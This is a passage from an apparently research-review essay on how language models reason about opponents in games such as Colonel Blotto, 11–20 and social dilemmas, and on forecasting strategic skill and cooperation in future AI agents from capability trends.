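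To exploit an opponent, a player needs the right belief about how that opponent plays, and models often fail to infer this from past moves. A deep reasoner with a wrong belief may do worse than a player who doesn't try to exploit the opponent at all.

### People and models in a Colonel Blotto tournament

In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) compared people and models in a zero-sum game where equilibrium play is safe but exploiting opponents does far better. In their version of Colonel Blotto, two candidates each divide 100 campaign trips among nine states. The candidate who makes more trips to a state wins it, and whoever wins more states wins the match. Every entry plays every other entry once, so a good entry has to do well against the whole field.

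The obvious entry splits the trips almost equally, with 11 or 12 to each state. A player who expects this can neglect one state and win the other eight. The next player neglects two, and so on. Dagaev and colleagues define a player's level as the number of neglected states. Neglecting more states stops being useful after level 4, because a player with only four strong states needs to win something in a neglected state to get a majority.

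About 55% of the 205 people in the first tournament entered at level 4, the only level with a clear advantage over the equal split in all three tournaments. Dagaev and colleagues conclude that deeper reasoning helps only when a player reaches the right level. This may be too strong, because their analysis seems to use the points awarded to the top 100 entries, not the number of matches won. An entry at level 2 or 3 could have won more matches than the equal split without reaching the top 100.

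The winner of that tournament scored 166 points in 204 matches. A player using an equilibrium mix would have averaged at least 102. The difference roughly indicates how much a player can gain by judging a weak field correctly, although the winner among 205 entries was probably also lucky.

In the third tournament, 207 human entries faced 207 entries by language models from 2025 or earlier. The top ten were all human. The model entries were more formulaic, and 27% used the equal split or something close to it, compared with 7% of human entries. The published scores work out to an average of about 238 of 413 points for human entries and about 175 for model entries.

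Scores varied widely around the overall average, however. The strongest reasoning models did better than the average human entrant, with Gemini 2.5 Pro averaging 294 points, Grok 4 291, GPT-5 277 and o3 268. The human entrants were volunteers recruited through the researchers' social media and YouTube, and more than half came from mathematics, computing or the natural sciences, so they may have been harder to beat than most people.

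Within model families, the effect of size was inconsistent. Average scores rose with size for OpenAI's open models (93 points at 20B parameters and 174 at 120B) and Llama (67 at 8B, 132 at 70B and 156 at 405B), but fell for Qwen3 (169 at 8B, 147 at 14B and 79 at 32B). Moonshot's Kimi K2 averaged 129 in its standard version and 210 in its thinking version, which suggests that reasoning training helps a model play against varied opponents. Each of these averages comes from only five to ten entries.

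These scores measure how well models did against one set of opponents, so they don't show whether the models would play differently against a weaker set. Sohail and colleagues found more direct evidence of adaptation, since GPT-5 usually played one level above its opponent, but they found this only against simple programs.

Most people in the Blotto tournaments changed their strategies little from one tournament to the next, even though they could enter a different one each time and models made up about a tenth of the entries in the second tournament and half in the third. The students in Barak and Costa-Gomes's study did change their guesses, but they faced only models and had a much simpler choice. In Blotto, a person who expects cleverer opponents still has to work out which of the nine states those opponents will neglect.

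## What the trends suggest about future agents

Companies have begun to use language models as agents that buy, negotiate and compete on someone's behalf. We can forecast how well the next generations of these agents will reason about other players by extrapolating the growth in measured depth of strategic reasoning, by inferring strategic skill from the growth in general capabilities, or by arguing from the mechanism that lets models reason for longer. These methods rest on different assumptions, so one can fail even if the others work.

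### Extending the growth in measured depth

The most direct way to forecast the strategic depth of future agents is to plot depth against release date and extend the line. This works only if successive models take the same test, the test can measure deeper reasoning than current models show, and models reason as deeply as they can when taking it. Kader and Lee's results come closest to a trend, with gains of one or two steps between standard and reasoning models. But developers introduce reasoning training only once, and two points aren't enough to tell whether the next generation will gain as much again.

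The broadest comparison shows little sign of a trend. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (April 2026), Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.90 for strategic depth and from 0.62 to 0.85 for coordination. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The standard deviation divided by the mean was 0.06 for coordination, 0.11 for strategic depth and, calculated from the published rates, about 0.52 for cooperation. Affonso concludes that competitive play converges across developers and generations while cooperation diverges.

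The evidence for convergence is weaker than it looks, because similar scores can also mean that a test fails to separate good players from bad ones. Affonso found no detectable difference in coordination, competition or depth between models whose trials differed about thirtyfold in cost. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, did far worse than the other models in Shadarevian and colleagues' new card games. The measures for competitive games also record how high a model bids and how much its bids vary, which are weak indicators of whether the bids were good.

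Tests that current models nearly pass can't show further growth either. Suppose a test requires ten steps and errors are independent.

| Success per step | Score on the ten-step test | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 6,931 |

A model with 99.99% success per step can complete about a hundred times as many steps before making an error as one with 99%, but on ten-step problems it scores less than ten points higher. The difference between 99.9% and 99.99% is about two wrong answers in 200 trials, which a badly worded prompt could hide. These figures assume that errors are independent, which real errors are not, but scores bunch together near the top of any test. GPT-6 Astra already chose correctly almost every time in the card games that Shadarevian and colleagues could solve exactly, so a better successor could score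 only slightly higher on them.

A version of the Ring 11–20 game with 100 numbers in the circle instead of ten could distinguish 99 steps of reasoning. The prompt would still have to state the opponents' level, as Zhang and Sarkar's did.

### Inferring strategic skill from general capabilities

General capabilities have a much better record of measurement. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a task a model can complete, counting length by the time a human expert needs. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50% time horizon is the length at which METR expects a model to succeed half the time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the estimate as a logistic curve fitted to the logarithm of human time, which one can write as

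P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR's earlier plot showed the time horizon doubling about every four months, or growing about eightfold in a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and shows some capabilities still growing exponentially. According to its full title, these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure".

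The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

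The other main measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research institute Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Some of that gap is probably because developers have put more effort into reasoning models.

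Neither METR's time horizon nor the Epoch index tests reasoning about opponents. METR's horizon comes from software tasks, where a correct program stays correct regardless of what others expect the model to write. In the 11–20 game, a request of 17 stops being the best reply as soon as the opponent moves from 18 to 17. METR's horizon also relies on how long tasks take humans, which is a poor guide to strategic difficulty because a person can take a minute to choose a number whether they reason one step or five. The Epoch index averages over so many skills that it can rise even if one of them does not improve.

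These trends can be used as a forecast only if strategic skill rises with general capability, and the evidence for that is mixed. The strongest general models won most in Shadarevian and colleagues' tournament, but apparently more through planning than through reasoning about opponents. In Xie and colleagues' hide-and-seek game, larger models did not consistently do better. As models improve in general, there is therefore more reason to expect better planning and fewer mistakes than deeper reasoning about others.

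The general trends are also in dispute. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI and Google data that the tasks models complete in real research work are far shorter than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is widening. Both claims could be right if benchmarks favour tasks with clear measures of success. If skill on software benchmarks carries over imperfectly to real software work, it is risky to assume that it carries over to negotiation.

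### Arguing from mechanism

Models that make fewer errors per step, catch more of their errors and have more tokens should manage more best responses in a row. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, combined with better logical reasoning and tool use. A chain of best responses, like a long software task, has to be worked through step by step, so these gains would plausibly carry over.

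Catching errors can matter as much as avoiding them. A model that errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten of those errors has an effective error rate of 0.1%. If errors are independent, it can complete chains of steps about ten times as long, half the time, as it could without repairs.

This argument is a reason to expect better play only if models are limited by how many steps they can reason. Some models can already carry out nine steps when the prompt states the opponent's level, and few opponents require that many. Suppose the opponent in the 11–20 game reasons two steps and asks for 18. The best reply is 17, which takes three steps, so a model that can reason 90 steps has no advantage over one that can reason nine. Either model earns 37 if it judges the opponent correctly, and 16 or 18 if it is off by one step. A model that is right half the time averages 27, and one that is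 right 80% of the time averages 33.

A longer thinking budget has the same limitation. It helps a model finish comparing its options, but it can't supply missing information about the opponent. This mechanism is good evidence that future models will be able to reason further, but much weaker evidence that they will choose deeper replies or earn higher payoffs from them.

### What better payoff reasoning does to cooperation

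Better reasoning can also change how agents treat each other. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared standard and reasoning models from four developers. In its public goods game, each of four players could keep 100 points or contribute them to a pot, which was doubled and divided equally. A player who contributes gets back only 50 of those 100 points, whatever the others do. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials, and the reasoning model o1 in 20. The contribution rate also fell from 100% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 2% for its thinking version, and from 23% for DeepSeek-V3 to 0% for the reasoning model R1.

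Most of these pairs differ in more than reasoning. When Li and Shirado turned on extended thinking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its cooperation fell only from 99% to 93%. GPT-4o's cooperation fell more, from 96% to 33%, when a prompt required it to write 15 reasoning steps first.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a more complex game. Seven copies of a model played for 15 rounds, choosing each time between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not. Out of 20 tokens a round, Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 on average and o1-mini only 5.4. However, the reasoning model o3-mini cooperated more as its reasoning effort increased. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, though the last figure comes from a single run. Its earnings fell from 43.7 to 36.9 tokens a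 round between low and high effort. Each copy would have earned 40 if none had contributed, so costly punishment probably consumed some of the gains from cooperation.

In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (October 2026), de Melo, Feng and colleagues found that reasoning models cooperated more than their predecessors. They used a harmony game, in which cooperating is the better move whatever the other player does. Cooperating earns 8 or 7 points, depending on the other player's move, and defecting earns 7 or 3. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated in every round, while Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated only about 60% of the time. The older models often copied an opponent's defection, even though this lowered their own scores.

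| Game | Gain from cooperating if others cooperate | Gain if others defect | Standard models cooperating | Reasoning models cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, one round (Li and Shirado) | −50 | −50 | 23–100% | 0–93% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, one round (Li and Shirado) | −100 | −100 | 3–100% | 0–96% |
| Harmony game, 20 rounds (de Melo and colleagues) | +1 | +4 | about 60% | 100% |

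Better payoff reasoning explains both findings. A model that compares its own payoffs correctly will defect in the one-round dilemmas and cooperate in the harmony game. A model that cooperates out of habit, or matches what it has just seen, often won't. The harmony result is evidence against a general tendency to defect in reasoning models, but it doesn't show that they act for the other player's benefit.

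This explanation also fits repeated games, where cooperating can benefit the player who does it. In de Melo and colleagues' repeated prisoner's dilemma, the reasoning models cooperated 91% of the time with opponents who usually rewarded it and 18% of the time with opponents who exploited it. In Affonso's mostly repeated games, turning on thinking hardly changed cooperation for Claude Haiku 4.5 (39.8% to 39.3%) or Gemini 2.5 Flash (28.5% to 26.5%). DeepSeek's R1 cooperated somewhat more than V3 (36.6% versus 31.0%).

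De Melo and colleagues caution that their two groups of models differ in training, size and safety tuning as well as reasoning. They reran the harmony game with thinking effort set to the minimum, and the newer models defected only once. This suggests that the improvement comes partly from training and doesn't depend on long thinking.

Agents that reason accurately about their own payoffs can leave their group worse off. In Li and Shirado's repeated game, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points and groups of four o1 players earned 740. These figures appear to be gains beyond the groups' endowments, since full cooperation over ten rounds would add 4,000 points. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, but each additional o1 player lowered the group's total. An agent that looks like an improvement to its owner could therefore make a market or a shared project worse once many people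 use it.

Whether future agents behave this way will also depend on what their developers train them to value. The table shows how often models cooperated in Affonso's games across successive releases.

| Model line | Cooperation rate, oldest to newest |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini (4o, 4.1, 5) | 50.3%, 38.5%, 6.3% |
| OpenAI full-size (4.1, 5.3, 5.4) | 53.7%, 23.0%, 48.4% |
| Gemini Flash (2.0, 2.5, 3) | 8.3%, 28.5%, 56.8% |
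| Gemini Pro (3, 3.1) | 56.2%, 35.7% |
| Claude Opus (4.5, 4.6) | 70.4%, 71.5% |

Affonso describes a steady fall at OpenAI and a steady rise at Google, but both patterns hold only for the smaller models. All these models became more capable with each release, so capability alone can't predict the direction of the next change.

Part of the difference in how often the models cooperated comes from their opponents. The leading models played only fixed programs, while the smaller ones also played each other. In 72% of Claude Opus 4.6's decisions after the first round, its opponent had just cooperated, compared with 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5. If both models' opponents had cooperated half the time, Opus would have cooperated in about 49% of these decisions instead of 68%, and Haiku would have stayed at 37%. This adjustment may be too large, because cooperating also leads opponents to cooperate more.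 Different makers' models probably differ, but by less than the published rates suggest.

### From a stated game to an open situation

In nearly all these experiments, the prompt lists the players, their options and the payoffs, but a deployed agent usually has to find these out for itself. For example, a supplier might tell a purchasing agent that a delivery will be late unless the buyer accepts a higher price. The supplier could be bluffing, facing a real shortage, or testing how the buyer will behave in later deals. The agent has to work out which game it is in, who else is involved and what they want before it can calculate a best response.

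Improving only an agent's calculation would have a limited effect if it often misidentifies the game, the players or their aims. Suppose it has an 80% chance of identifying each of these correctly and a 90% chance of calculating correctly. If these successes are independent, it gets everything right 46% of the time. Raising calculation accuracy to 99% increases this to 51%, while instead raising the accuracy of each identification to 90% increases it to 66%.

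Current models have some ability to recognise what kind of game a situation is. De Melo and colleagues presented their games as investments in a green or a blue project, and GPT-5.2 still recognised that green was better whatever the other player did. The older models had passed every comprehension quiz in the study, so a model can repeat the rules without recognising what kind of game they describe. But the prompt gave all the payoffs, so even the newer models didn't have to work those out themselves.

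Results on METR's new tasks suggest that open-ended situations remain harder for models, though none of the reported tasks involves an opponent. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations that models designed to be useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in a game with stated payoffs. Developers could therefore improve play in such games much faster than they improve an agent's judgement about a supplier.

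### Conditional forecasts

The probabilities in this table are rough judgements for the period to the end of 2027. Someone who weighs the evidence differently could reasonably change them by 10 or 20 percentage points.

| Condition | Forecast | Probability | Would raise it | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt states the opponent's depth | A leading model carries out 30 best responses in an unfamiliar game at least 80% of the time | 85% | High scores in Ring games with larger circles | Miscounts that grow with the number of steps |
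| The model has to infer the opponent's depth from past moves | Leading models find the best-paying reply nearly as often as when told the depth | 40% | A gap that shrinks with each release | A gap that persists as general capabilities rise |
| Makers don't agree on how agents should cooperate | Their leading models still differ by at least 30 points in the same repeated dilemmas | 75% | More changes in opposite directions between releases | Similar rates once all models face the same opponents |
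| Agents work without stated rules or payoffs | Scores in stated games rise faster than results in open negotiations | 75% | Continued weakness on tasks that need judgement | Agents that identify rivals and their aims without help |

The forecast about inferring an opponent's depth of reasoning matters most for what agents will earn, and a fairly cheap experiment could test it. Researchers could give successive releases of one model the same record of an opponent's moves, with and without a sentence stating how that opponent chooses, and score each reply by its expected payoff against the actual opponent.
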